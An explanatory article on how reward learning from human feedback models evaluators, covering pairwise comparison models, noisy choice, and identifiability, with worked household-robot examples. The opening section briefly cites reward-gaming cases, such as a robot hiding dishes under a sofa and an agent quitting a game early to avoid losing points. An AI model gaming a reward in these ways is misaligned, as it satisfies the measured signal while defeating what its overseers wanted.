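# Formal models of human feedback for learning reward functions

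## From watching an agent to fitting a reward function

Reward learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods for training an agent whose goal nobody can write down. People watch the agent and react by choosing the better of two clips, giving star ratings, complaining, or taking over and finishing the task themselves. A program then looks for a reward function that would explain those reactions. The reward function scores each step of the agent's behaviour, and the agent trains to earn a high score. Developers of language models use the method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Much of the theory comes from work on simulated robots and video games, where the parts of the method are easier to see.

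To infer a reward function from a person's clicks, a learner must assume how the person's preferences affect which button they press. Two learners with different assumptions can infer different reward functions from the same clicks.

### An agent without a reward function

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Metz, Lindner and colleagues, uses the running example of a household robot that has just arrived in a new home. The robot has to shelve cups and mop floors the way its owners like.

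The usual mathematical frame for such a problem is the Markov decision process. In the notation of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, it consists of a set of states (where the robot, the cups and the mop are), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function r(s, a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions: for each state it gives a probability to each action. When the robot follows a policy it produces a trajectory, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and any unbroken stretch of a trajectory is a segment. The return of a trajectory or segment is the discounted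 sum of its rewards:

R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the third step adds 0.81 to the return. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

The robot can observe or estimate everything in that list except r, and r is hard to write by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows which function. Simple substitutes can reward the wrong behavior. For example, a rule that rewarded the robot for every dirty dish its camera no longer detected would also reward it for pushing the dishes under the sofa. Kaufmann and colleagues collect real cases of this kind, including an agent that quit a game early to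 avoid losing points.

The owners also can't score every step by hand, since deep reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Demonstrations help where people can give them, but many robots have bodies that no person can easily control, and a learner that infers its goal from demonstrations has trouble outperforming the demonstrator. So the learner needs a way to generalise from a small number of human reactions. A reward function fitted to those reactions provides one, because it can score any amount of new behaviour without a person's involvement.

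### From a target to a feedback value

What exactly happens when an owner reacts to the robot? Metz and colleagues break the event into parts.

First the system picks a piece of behaviour to ask about, called the target. The rule for picking it is the target distribution, T. This rule may be to draw at random from the robot's recent behaviour, or to search for the most informative questions.

The interface then records what the evaluator does. This raw record is the measurement, m, a list of variables such as a button press, a slider position, a sound recording or a response time. The measurement depends on what Metz and colleagues call the feedback state, which has human, interface and agent parts. The human part covers what the evaluator knows and how tired she is. The interface part covers the information on her screen, the inputs available to her and the stage of training. The agent part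 includes the current model and its computing budget. For example, the same owner may press a different button at eleven at night, or when the screen shows the kitchen from another angle.

The last step, the translation φ, turns m into a (target, feedback value) pair that a reward model can train on. Here is the chain for four reactions to the robot.

| What the owner does | Measurement | Target | Feedback value |
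|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of two clips | "left" | the two segments | left > right |
| Rates an evening's tidying | 4 stars out of 5 | one whole episode | 4 |
| Remarks, "You got the carpet wet again" | a sound recording | some stretch of the mopping, or wet carpets in general | −1 |
| Takes a cup from the robot's gripper and puts it on the upper shelf | joint positions and a time stamp | the robot's placement and the owner's | owner's > robot's |

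For the click and the stars, φ just copies the feedback, as most machine-learning work assumes. The remark about the carpet needs much more processing. Metz and colleagues mention a sentiment classifier as a simple φ for language, one that maps an utterance to −1, 0 or +1. Such a classifier would label the remark negative, but it would not identify the half-minute that prompted it. If the system assigns the −1 to the whole evening, it also penalizes the good shelving of the cups.

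The correction poses a different problem, because it can be translated in two equally natural ways. One records that the owner's placement is better than the robot's. The other treats her placement as an instruction and gives it a value of up to 1, where 1 means that she did the best thing possible. An owner who reached for the nearest free shelf has told the robot only that her placement is better than its own, not how close it is to the best possible.

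The correction and the remark are also both unsolicited. When the system asks for feedback, T is known because the system chose the question. When the owner volunteers feedback, she chooses the target, and Metz and colleagues represent her choice as a separate distribution, T_H, which may differ from T. Suppose the robot carries a hundred cups, spills from two, and receives three comments: one complaint for each spill and one kind word. A learner that treated the comments as a random sample of trips would estimate that two thirds of trips go badly, when only 2% did. The owner's silence about the other 97 trips is also informative, though she may have been either content with them or in another room. An unsolicited thumbs-down probably reflects a stronger reaction than one given on request.

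Metz and colleagues drew on 141 papers to build a taxonomy that sorts feedback along nine dimensions. One is how the evaluator comes to give feedback. The others are the feedback's intent, whether it is explicit or implicit, whether it compares targets, how abstract its content is, whether the target actually occurred, how long a stretch it covers, how many answers the evaluator could choose from, and whether there are other sources of feedback.

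### What translation leaves out

φ translates a measurement into a value but doesn't give the probability of the measurement, which matters when two records disagree. If the owner prefers the left clip on Monday and the right one on Tuesday, φ returns "left > right" and then "right > left". Both are correct translations, and φ doesn't determine which one the reward function should fit. Metz and colleagues list precision among seven qualities of good feedback and propose estimating it by asking about the same target several times, but φ has no place for the measured spread of answers in the fit. Without the probability of each measurement, we also can't determine how much unlimited feedback would reveal, since that depends on which answers each candidate reward function makes likely.

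*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents each piece of feedback as D = G(past states and actions; Θ), where Θ is the person's unobserved preferences and G is whatever process turns preferences and observations into data. The learner sees D and the past behaviour and has to infer Θ, which it cannot begin to do without some assumption about G.

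A human model is an assumption about how likely an evaluator is to give each possible piece of feedback, given a candidate reward function and what the evaluator saw. With this model, the learner can use maximum likelihood to choose the candidate reward function under which the recorded feedback was most probable. A Bayesian learner also needs a human model, because it multiplies the same probabilities by a prior to get a distribution over reward functions. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, point out that learning from demonstrations, good/bad signals or comparisons always depends on some such model, and that the common ones treat people as perfectly rational or at least free of systematic bias.

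Stars show the difference between translating and modelling. A bare φ turns four stars into the number 4, which treats the step from three stars to four as equal to the step from four to five, for every owner. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, a method for learning one reward function from several kinds of feedback at once, use an ordered logit model instead. The evaluator perceives the return of the episode plus some random error, and reports the star band into which the perceived value falls. If F is the logistic curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and the bands have edges ψ₁ < ψ₂ < …, then

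P(k stars) = F(ψₖ − R) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R).

If the edges are at −2, −1, 1 and 2 and an episode has a return of 0.5, the owner gives three stars with probability 0.44, four with 0.20 and five with 0.18. A single four-star rating is therefore weak evidence about the return. The same rating from a stricter owner, whose edges are higher, may indicate a higher return.

The same paper also models when an owner presses the robot's stop button. At each step, the chance of a stop is 1 − exp(−λ × shortfall). The shortfall adds up how far the robot's recent actions fell below the best available ones (older mistakes can count for less), and λ measures how unforgiving the owner is. If one mistake brings λ × shortfall to 0.5, the chance of a stop is 39%. A second mistake of the same size raises it to 63%, if the first still counts in full. An evening with no stop is also data, because the model assigns a probability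 to the owner not pressing the button.

The feedback state is also useful here. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets the reliability of a choice vary with contextual information about the person who makes it. For example, a record that the owner was tired can change how much weight the click deserves, though not what "left" translates to.

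### Fitting a reward function to clicks

For pairwise comparisons the standard human model is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If A and B are segments with returns R(A) and R(B),

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The log-odds of preferring A equal the difference between the returns, so equal returns give a probability of 1/2. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. A rationality parameter β can multiply the difference in returns, and a larger β represents a more reliable evaluator. Many papers, and the example below, set β to 1.

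Maximising the likelihood then means minimising the logistic loss, which is the sum of −log σ(R(winner) − R(loser)) over all comparisons. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is logistic regression on the difference between the two segments' features.

Suppose the robot's reward has just two unknown weights, one for each cup shelved and one for each drip on the carpet, and ignore discounting. Clip A shows two cups shelved and a dry carpet. Clip B shows two cups shelved and one drip. An owner who compares them ten times, on different days, picks A eight times. Both clips have the same number of cups, so the difference in return, d, is the penalty for one drip. At d = 0 the loss over the ten comparisons is 6.93. At d = 3 it is 6.49, because the eight choices of A become very likely but the two choices of B become very unlikely, and each of those two adds more than three to the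 loss. The loss reaches its minimum, 5.00, when the predicted share equals the observed one, σ(d) = 0.8. This gives d = log 4 ≈ 1.39, so the fitted weight of a drip is −1.39.

Now a clip C, with three cups and one drip, beats B in six comparisons out of ten. The drips cancel, so each cup adds log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 to the reward. The fitted function can also predict how A compares with C, a pair nobody has judged. A leads by 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98, so the owner should prefer it about 73% of the time. On these figures, one drip lowers the reward as much as 3.4 cups raise it, and the robot can use that ratio to plan in situations that no clip showed.

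If A had won all ten comparisons, the loss would have kept falling however large the penalty for a drip became. Practical systems prevent this unlimited growth by penalizing large weights or using a method with the same effect.

### The pipeline of 2017

The common way to do this at scale goes back to Christiano and colleagues. They built on earlier work that learned rewards from comparisons, but used deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward, and took on much harder tasks. Their method runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in the environment and trains on the rewards that the current reward network predicts. The second takes pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person to compare. The third fits the reward network to all the comparisons so far and passes the updated network back to the policy.

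The clips lasted one to two seconds. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and typically answered in three to five seconds. Each experiment with real people took between half an hour and five hours of their time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, which was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robotics tasks in the study. About an hour of feedback also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behavior for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

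Each part of Metz and colleagues' scheme has a counterpart in this system. For the target distribution, the system trained several reward networks on different samples of the data and selected the pairs on which their predictions varied most for people to compare. The paper calls this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made results worse. The translation records people's answers almost unchanged, apart from two small decisions. The system recorded "equally good" as half a vote for each clip, and it discarded pairs marked "can't compare". Discarding those pairs is harmless only if people's inability to compare two clips is unrelated to the clips' rewards, so it relies on an assumption about how people answer.

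Christiano and colleagues amended the human model by assuming that the person answers at random in 10% of cases, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the right answer is. This changes the rewards inferred from the same twenty clicks by the robot's owner. The predicted share for A is now 0.9 σ(d) + 0.05, which equals 0.8 when σ(d) is 0.83 and d is log 5, or about 1.61 instead of 1.39. The reward for a cup rises from 0.41 to 0.45, and a drip now cancels out the reward from 3.6 cups instead of 3.4.

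Developers use the same formula for language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action, so a "trajectory" is a single step. Developers first fine-tune the model on good examples, then use the logistic loss to fit a reward model to pairwise choices between responses, then train the language model to score well while staying fairly close to its starting point. In one of the paper's example comparisons, the prompt is a question about who the South African president is, and the two responses are "Jacob Zuma" and a longer answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

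### Noise, identifiability and misspecification

Three things can stand between the clicks and the right reward function. They are easy to confuse, and they call for different remedies.

Noise is the randomness in the feedback once the reward function and the target are fixed. Comparing the same two clips ten times, the owner picked A eight times and B twice. Real evaluators are at least this variable. Kaufmann and colleagues collect agreement rates from past projects. In one, researchers choosing the best of four texts agreed with each other about 60% of the time, where chance would give 25%. They agreed with their paid labellers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. In a later project, labellers who had passed a screening agreed with each other in 73% of cases. These figures are not a clean measure of noise, because people disagree through real differences in taste as well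 as slips. More data reduces the error that noise causes. With ten comparisons, the range within one standard error of the estimated penalty for a drip is 0.7 to 2.5; with a thousand comparisons and the same share of choices, it would narrow to between 1.31 and 1.47.

Identifiability concerns what even unlimited feedback would leave undetermined, supposing the human model is exactly right. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every step the robot takes raises the totals of equal-length clips by the same amount, so no number of comparisons between such clips could reveal the change. Liu and colleagues note that pairwise data identify only differences in reward. Similarly, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) states that many reward functions generally maximise the likelihood, but only one does if the reward of some reference action is already known. The ambiguity can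 be resolved by adopting a convention, such as a fixed reference reward, or by asking a different kind of question. Some of these ambiguities are harmless, and it takes theorems to establish which ones. The noise in the feedback can also be unidentifiable. *CleanRM* (2026) deals with good/bad labels of which some unknown fraction are wrong. The noisy labels alone do not generally reveal that fraction, so the method needs a small set of labels known to be correct.

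Misspecification is a mismatch between the human model and the way people produce feedback. The plain Bradley-Terry model and the version with 10% random answers cannot both describe the robot's owner. With more comparisons, each would estimate the penalty for a drip more precisely, one near 1.39 and the other near 1.61, but the narrowing error bars would not reveal that at least one estimate was wrong. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that, in learning from behaviour, if a human model cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, nobody can recover the correct reward by inverting that model. Taken literally, this is too strong for practice, because both fits above agree that drips are bad and cups are good, and a robot might behave identically under either. Whether a misspecified model still leads to acceptable behaviour depends on the kind of error.

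Models of the human differ mostly in what they assume the evaluator responds to. The most common view treats feedback as a noisy choice of the behaviour with the higher return. Its general form, reward-rational choice, also covers demonstrations, corrections and many other kinds of feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives the probability of any choice c under this model as proportional to exp(β × return of the behaviour that c stands for). Another view holds that people judge decisions, so they approve of a segment more the closer its actions come to the best ones available, even if its return is low. Other work models what the evaluator can see, because she reacts to what she believes happened and may not know that the robot dripped behind the sofa. Still other models handle labels that no single reward function explains, because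 the evaluators want different things or because their preferences are cyclic.

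## Feedback as a noisy choice of the behaviour with the higher return

The standard view of human feedback treats it as a choice among options, and assumes that people usually, but not always, pick the one that leads to better behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, turned this view into a general method. They argue that people reveal what they want all the time, often without meaning to. An owner who switches a robot off in a panic shows that whatever it was about to do has a very low reward. A row of shoes by the front door is also evidence of what people want, because somebody took the trouble to line them up.

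### Options and the behaviour they stand for

The recipe needs a choice set C, which contains everything the evaluator could have done, and a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to robot behaviour. The grounding function is necessary because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a button press or a sentence. The human model is then

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))), summing over every option c′ in C.

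Here r(ψ(c)) is the return of the behaviour that option c stands for. If an option stands for several possible trajectories, the formula uses their average return. With two clips to choose from, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

| Feedback | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | the two clips | the clip itself |
| Demonstration | every trajectory the person could have shown | the trajectory itself |
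| Correction | every push she could have given the arm | the robot's path, bent by the push |
| Off switch | press it, or leave it alone | the path so far and then standing still; the path the robot was going to take |
| Reward or punishment | +1, −1 | what the robot did; what the person expected it to do |

A demonstrator isn't given a set of options, so the model assumes that she searched over all the trajectories she could have produced, and it compares hers with every one of them. Many papers use a step-by-step version, in which she picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β Q*(s, a)). Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

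A push on the robot's arm changes its position at one moment only, so the grounding has to extend the push to a whole trajectory. Jeon and colleagues take the path closest to the robot's original one that passes through the new position and keeps the same start and end. Their distance measure links neighbouring moments, so the path bends smoothly instead of jumping at a single point.

The off switch is a simpler case. Suppose the robot is about to tip a cup onto the carpet, which has a return of −3, while standing still has a return of 0. An owner with β = 1 presses the switch with probability σ(3), or about 0.95.

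The last row of the table treats +1 and −1 as choices between behaviours rather than amounts of reward, because experiments have found that people reward and punish relative to what they expected. +1 stands for what the robot did and −1 for what the owner expected, so an owner who expected better can give −1 for a decent evening's tidying. The learner therefore has to know what she expected. Star ratings are even harder to treat as choices between behaviours, since it is unclear which behaviour three stars would stand for. The ordered logit model that Baur and colleagues use for stars does not involve such a choice.

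Grounding resembles the translation step of the previous section, but it also covers the feedback the evaluator could have given but didn't. This matters when the feedback is language. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but an owner who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The formula captures this because its denominator includes the other instructions she might have given.

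### Where the exponential comes from

Economists and psychologists have used exponential choice rules since the 1950s. Jeon and colleagues justify the rule with an idea of Herbert Simon's, that people do not look for the best option but settle for one that is good enough. Suppose the best option has return r_max and the evaluator's choices fall short of it by ε on average:

Σ p(c) r(ψ(c)) = r_max − ε.

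Many probability distributions satisfy this equation. The principle of maximum entropy recommends the most spread-out one, the one with the largest −Σ p(c) log p(c), because any other would build in some further assumption about the evaluator. To find it, attach a multiplier β to the equation above and a multiplier μ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative for each p(c) to zero gives

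−log p(c) − 1 + β r(ψ(c)) + μ = 0.

So log p(c) equals β r(ψ(c)) plus a constant, and p(c) is therefore proportional to exp(β r(ψ(c))). The rationality parameter β is the value that makes the average shortfall equal ε.

At β = 0 the evaluator is equally likely to choose any option, so the feedback carries no information about the reward. As β rises, the average return of her choices gets closer to the highest available, and in the limit of infinite β she always picks a best option. Each choice then becomes a set of hard constraints requiring the chosen behaviour to have a return at least as high as every alternative. A negative β describes an evaluator who favours worse options.

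If the returns of two clips differ by 1, an evaluator with an average shortfall of 0.2 picks the worse clip 20% of the time, which gives β = log 4 ≈ 1.39. If she halves the shortfall, β rises to log 9 ≈ 2.20. If the returns instead differ by 3 and her average shortfall is 0.2, she picks the worse clip once in fifteen times, and β ≈ 0.88. The derivation therefore gives the exponential form for each choice set separately, but no reason to expect β to be the same across choice sets.

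### A push and a comparison

Suppose the robot is carrying a full cup past a carpet. Each extra second lowers the reward by 1, and each metre over the carpet lowers it by an unknown amount w. The learner starts by assigning equal probability to three possible owners: a relaxed one (w = 0.5), a careful one (w = 1.5) and a strict one (w = 3). It assumes β = 2 throughout.

The robot is heading across two metres of carpet. The owner can leave it alone, nudge it onto a path with one metre of carpet and one extra second, or shove it onto a path with no carpet and three extra seconds. The returns are −2w, −w − 1 and −3 respectively. She nudges it. For the careful owner the returns are −3, −2.5 and −3, so the probability of a nudge is e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁶) = 0.58. A relaxed owner would more likely have left the robot alone, and a strict one would more likely have shoved it.

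Later she compares two clips. One shows a path across a metre of carpet, and the other shows a path that takes a second longer and stays off the carpet. She prefers the slower path, a choice that has probability σ(2(w − 1)). To combine the two pieces of feedback, the learner multiplies their probabilities and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

| Owner | Probability of the nudge | Probability of preferring the slower clip | Product | Belief after both |
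|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed, w = 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 12% |
| Careful, w = 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 69% |
| Strict, w = 3 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 19% |

From the comparison alone, the learner would have given the strict owner the highest probability, 50%. The nudge lowers that probability, because the owner could have shoved instead, and a strict owner would have been more likely to do so.

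Multiplying the probabilities of the two pieces of feedback is valid only if they are independent given the reward. This assumption is reasonable when the system decides what feedback to ask for. It fails when the owner chooses the kind of feedback, because an owner who uses the off switch has also decided against a push. Jeon and colleagues model the choice of feedback type as another noisy choice, which they call meta-choice. They tested it in a simulated grid with patches of lava, where the person could correct the agent or turn it off. When every available correction led through lava, the person turned the agent off, and a learner that took the rejected corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad.

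### What the view has in its favour

The formula's main advantage is that it covers many kinds of evidence. To add a new kind, a designer only has to specify the options and what each one stands for. Jeon and colleagues give the hypothetical example of asking a person to mark the best stretch of a given length in a trajectory. The options are all the stretches of that length, each stands for itself, and the formula gives the likelihood of the person's choice.

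Fitting can also be easy. Suppose the reward is linear, r = w·Φ, where Φ lists the features of a trajectory, such as metres of carpet and seconds taken. A choice c* then adds

−β w·Φ(c*) + log Σ exp(β w·Φ(c))

to the loss, where Φ(c) means the features of the behaviour that c stands for. The first term is a straight line in w. The second is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of straight lines, which is always convex. A sum of convex terms is convex, so a learner that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a minimum that is only locally best. This holds for pushes, comparisons and off-switch presses alike. It does not hold for the step-by-step model of demonstrations, because Q* itself bends as w changes, and a neural-network reward loses it as well.

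The learner can also use the probability of each answer to choose which question to ask. Jeon and colleagues choose the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the reward. Suppose the robot has received no feedback about which of the three possible owners it has, and can ask whether avoiding a metre of carpet is worth some number of extra seconds. Asking about one second would yield 0.32 bits on average, and asking about two would yield 0.42. Asking about four would yield only 0.05, because all three owners would probably say no.

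A learner can use the same rule to choose which kind of feedback to request. In simulated grids, Jeon and colleagues found that it was better to request demonstrations early on, when the learner knew little, and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. For this experiment they treated every answer as a hard constraint and picked the query that would rule out the most remaining reward functions, so the finding applies to evaluators who make no mistakes.

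### Two uses in 2026

Baur and colleagues' method, MAVRL, applies the multiplication rule to comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. Only the comparisons and demonstrations use a noisy-choice likelihood. An exact Bayesian calculation would be far too slow, so MAVRL uses variational inference. A neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each state and action. In training, the program draws rewards from these distributions, computes the probability of each piece of feedback given those rewards, and adjusts the network to raise the sum of the log-probabilities. A penalty keeps the distributions close to a standard normal prior. Demonstrations and stops also depend on Q*, so a second network estimates it, and another term in the objective keeps the two networks consistent. On small grids, training took about 5 seconds, compared with about 155 seconds for a standard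 sampling method.

Baur and colleagues scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. With all four kinds of feedback, MAVRL scored between 93 and 100 in six simulated environments, but the mixture in those runs also contained more feedback in total. When they held the total to 64 pieces, the mixture often did worse than a single kind of feedback on the grids. On one grid, the mixture scored 46 and comparisons alone scored 75. The benefit of mixing depends on whether the added kind of feedback gives the learner more information than the feedback it replaces.

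MAVRL does not need the hand-set weights that earlier methods used to balance the different kinds of feedback, but its noise parameters play a similar role. If the learner in the carpet example assumes β = 1 for the nudge instead of 2, its belief that the owner is careful falls from 69% to 49%. Baur and colleagues note that a learner could also infer these parameters. They simulated their evaluators from the same families of likelihood that MAVRL assumes, so the main results test the inference but not whether those likelihoods describe how people behave.

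*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* applies the same framework to a teacher who knows the true reward. The teacher wants to convey it with as little feedback as possible, in a way that still works in new environments. The teacher is an expert with infinite β, so each piece of feedback becomes one or more linear constraints on w. The algorithm first picks the environments that make the most new constraints available, then picks feedback within them that covers those constraints. In a small grid world, agents taught this way lost no reward in unseen layouts, while agents taught with randomly chosen feedback did worse.

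The paper also compares kinds of feedback on an equal budget. With five queries each, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards, since one demonstration rules out many alternatives. This agrees with Jeon and colleagues' finding about early requests. But the ranking can depend on how the queries are chosen. In a second world, with lava, random stops were more informative than random comparisons, because the stops came just before the agent stepped into the lava, while two trajectories picked at random rarely differed in whether they touched it. The paper leaves noisy human feedback for later work.

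### What the model takes for granted

Six assumptions stand behind the formula when a learner uses it in the usual way.

The first is that the learner knows the choice set. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* counts every possible push as an alternative to a correction, whereas the machine-teaching paper counts only the robot's original path. This difference can change what the learner infers. If we remove the shove from the choice set in the carpet example, the nudge has probability 0.27, 0.73 and 0.98 for the three owners, so it is now evidence for the strict owner. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) objects that the formula is not directly applicable to demonstrations, since taken literally it needs a large and possibly infinite set of options.

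The learner must also know the grounding, meaning what each option stands for. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that a single push changes several things at once. Dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and alters its posture, and any of these could be the reason for the push. They propose letting people move the objects instead while the robot repeats the same motion. In one test, an irrelevant cup stood beside the laptop. None of their models could identify from pushes which object mattered, but one of them could after learning from edits to the scene. They produced the training examples themselves, so we don't yet know how ordinary users would choose their edits.

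The third assumption is that β is constant. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) drops this assumption for demonstrations. People who demonstrate a task unprompted may attend to some features and neglect others, so the method gives each feature its own rationality parameter. It uses one set of values for the first demonstrations and another for those given after the robot has directed people's attention to the features they missed.

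Fourth, the model assumes the evaluator sees all of the behaviour. The formula scores everything the robot did, so it cannot represent an owner who failed to notice a drip behind the sofa.

Fifth, she judges by summed reward. The formula works with any score for a whole trajectory, but most learners add up rewards step by step. A clip in which the robot does an easy job badly can then score higher than one in which it does a hard job perfectly, if the easy job gives more reward.

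The last assumption is that there is one evaluator, or several who want the same thing, because the same r appears in every factor of the product. If two owners disagree about the carpet, the learner treats their feedback as coming from one owner with an unusually low β.

### Options that resemble one another

Researchers who work with the noisy-choice model have objected to the formula itself. The ratio of two options' probabilities is exp(β × the difference in their returns), because the denominators cancel, so it does not depend on the other options in the choice set. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it causes problems when some of the options are near-copies of each other.

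Suppose the robot's owner can walk round a table on the left or on the right, and the two routes are equally good. The model gives each a probability of one half. If the choice set instead contains one route on the left and three almost identical routes on the right, all with the same return, the probability of going left drops to a quarter, even though nothing about the owner or the table has changed.

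*LESS is More* (2020), by Bobu and colleagues, proposes a model that takes the similarity of the options into account. It divides the weight of each trajectory by the amount of company the trajectory has:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β r(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′), summing over every trajectory ξ′ in the choice set.

The similarity s is 1 for two trajectories with identical features and falls towards 0 as their features diverge. Three identical routes on the right each get a third of the weight, so the left and right again have equal total weight.

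Crowding also distorts what a learner infers from a demonstration. Suppose the learner is undecided between reward A, which makes the left route better by 1, and reward B, which makes each of the three right-hand routes better by 1. With β = 1, if the owner goes left, the standard model favours A by 4.4 to 1, while a model that counts the right-hand routes as one option favours A by only 2.7 to 1. If she goes right, the standard model favours B by 1.7 to 1, and the grouped model favours B by 2.7 to 1. So if people really choose between sides, a learner using the standard model infers too much from behaviour with few near-copies and too little from behaviour with many, as *LESS is More* argues. This is only a tendency, because if A also favoured some other crowded group of routes, a trip to the left could count for less under the standard model.

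A defender of noisy choice can accept this criticism and keep the exponential. The problem mainly affects demonstrations and corrections, where the learner has to construct the options itself, because a comparison of two clips contains no extra copies. The maximum-entropy argument also allows the correction, since Jeon and colleagues define entropy relative to a base measure, which is a weighting of the options before their returns are considered. Weighting every route equally gives the standard formula, while giving each side of the table equal weight and dividing it among the routes on that side gives the corrected one.

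The repair requires the learner to know which routes people regard as alike. This is easy for the table, but a robot arm can reach a shelf along countless paths, and a person may see two of them as the same movement or as different ones.

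## What the noisy-choice model allows a learner to recover

Because the noisy-choice model gives a probability to every possible answer, we can work out what a learner would know if the owner went on answering forever. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) did this for comparisons, demonstrations and several other kinds of data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They assumed an exactly correct human model and unlimited data, so their results are upper limits on what any algorithm could recover from the same feedback. One surprising result is that a noisy evaluator can reveal more about her reward function than one who never makes a mistake.

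### Reward functions that the data cannot separate

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that maps each reward function to the data it would produce in the long run. For comparisons, f(R) is the list of choice probabilities, one for each pair of clips. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of feedback can distinguish the two reward functions, so they belong to the same group. Unlimited feedback identifies the group that contains the true reward function, but the learner may settle on any member of that group.

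Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the designer wants to do with the reward function. Let g map each reward function to the desired result, such as the set of best policies for the owner's kitchen. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if all the reward functions in each group lead to the same result. This condition, written f ≤ g, means that f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). The same relation ranks data sources by how much they leave open, and the ranking forms a lattice. The ranking is partial because two sources may each distinguish reward functions that the other does not. Anything computed from the data has at least the same ambiguity, so later processing cannot recover a distinction missing from the feedback.

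The most common ambiguity is potential shaping, which assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. For example, if Φ is 2 whenever the robot holds a cup and 0 otherwise, and γ = 0.9, the robot earns an extra 1.8 for picking up a cup, loses 0.2 for each step it keeps holding it, and loses 2 for putting it down. The later losses cancel the bonus, so the robot gains no incentive to pick up cups, though a designer reading the reward function might think it does. If the robot picks up a cup, holds it for one step and puts it down, the discounted extras sum to 1.8 − 0.18 − 1.62 = 0. They also sum to 0 if it never puts the cup down. Over any endless trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the best policies stay the same.

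### How mistakes reveal magnitudes

Suppose three clips have returns of 0, 1 and 3, and the owner compares them with β = 1. She prefers the second to the first with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73, the third to the second with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88, and the third to the first with probability σ(3) ≈ 0.95. With enough repeated comparisons, the learner can estimate these probabilities as precisely as it needs to. It can then recover the gaps between the returns by taking the log-odds, which are 1, 2 and 3.

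An owner who never errs always prefers the second clip to the first and the third to the second, whether the returns are 0, 1 and 1.5 or 0, 1 and 1,000, so a learner can recover only their order from her answers. The noisy owner's mistakes are informative about magnitude because she makes more of them when two clips are close in return. If she erred in 10% of comparisons regardless of the clips, a learner could infer nothing about magnitude. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results rely heavily on the precise form of noise in the noisy-choice model, and that many other forms do not reveal magnitude in this way.

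If the owner compares segments of every length, the learner can recover the whole reward function, except for the rewards of steps that can never happen. The proof uses an unusual comparison, between a single-step segment and an empty one, whose return is 0. The log-odds of preferring the single step equal β times its reward, so dividing by β gives the reward.

Comparisons of whole trajectories determine less of the reward function. They cannot rule out potential shaping, as long as the potential is the same at every starting state, and they give no information about the rewards for steps that the robot can never reach. In the cup example, a segment that ended just after the robot picked up a cup would reveal the extra 1.8, but a whole trajectory would not. Neither ambiguity does any harm while the robot stays in the same environment.

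### Why order is not enough under chance

If outcomes were certain, a robot would need only the ranking of trajectories, because it could aim for the top one. Now suppose the three returns belong to three ways the evening might end: nothing put away (0), the cups put away (1), and the cups and plates put away (3). The robot can carry only the cups, which always works, or load everything onto one tray, which works half the time and otherwise leaves everything on the table.

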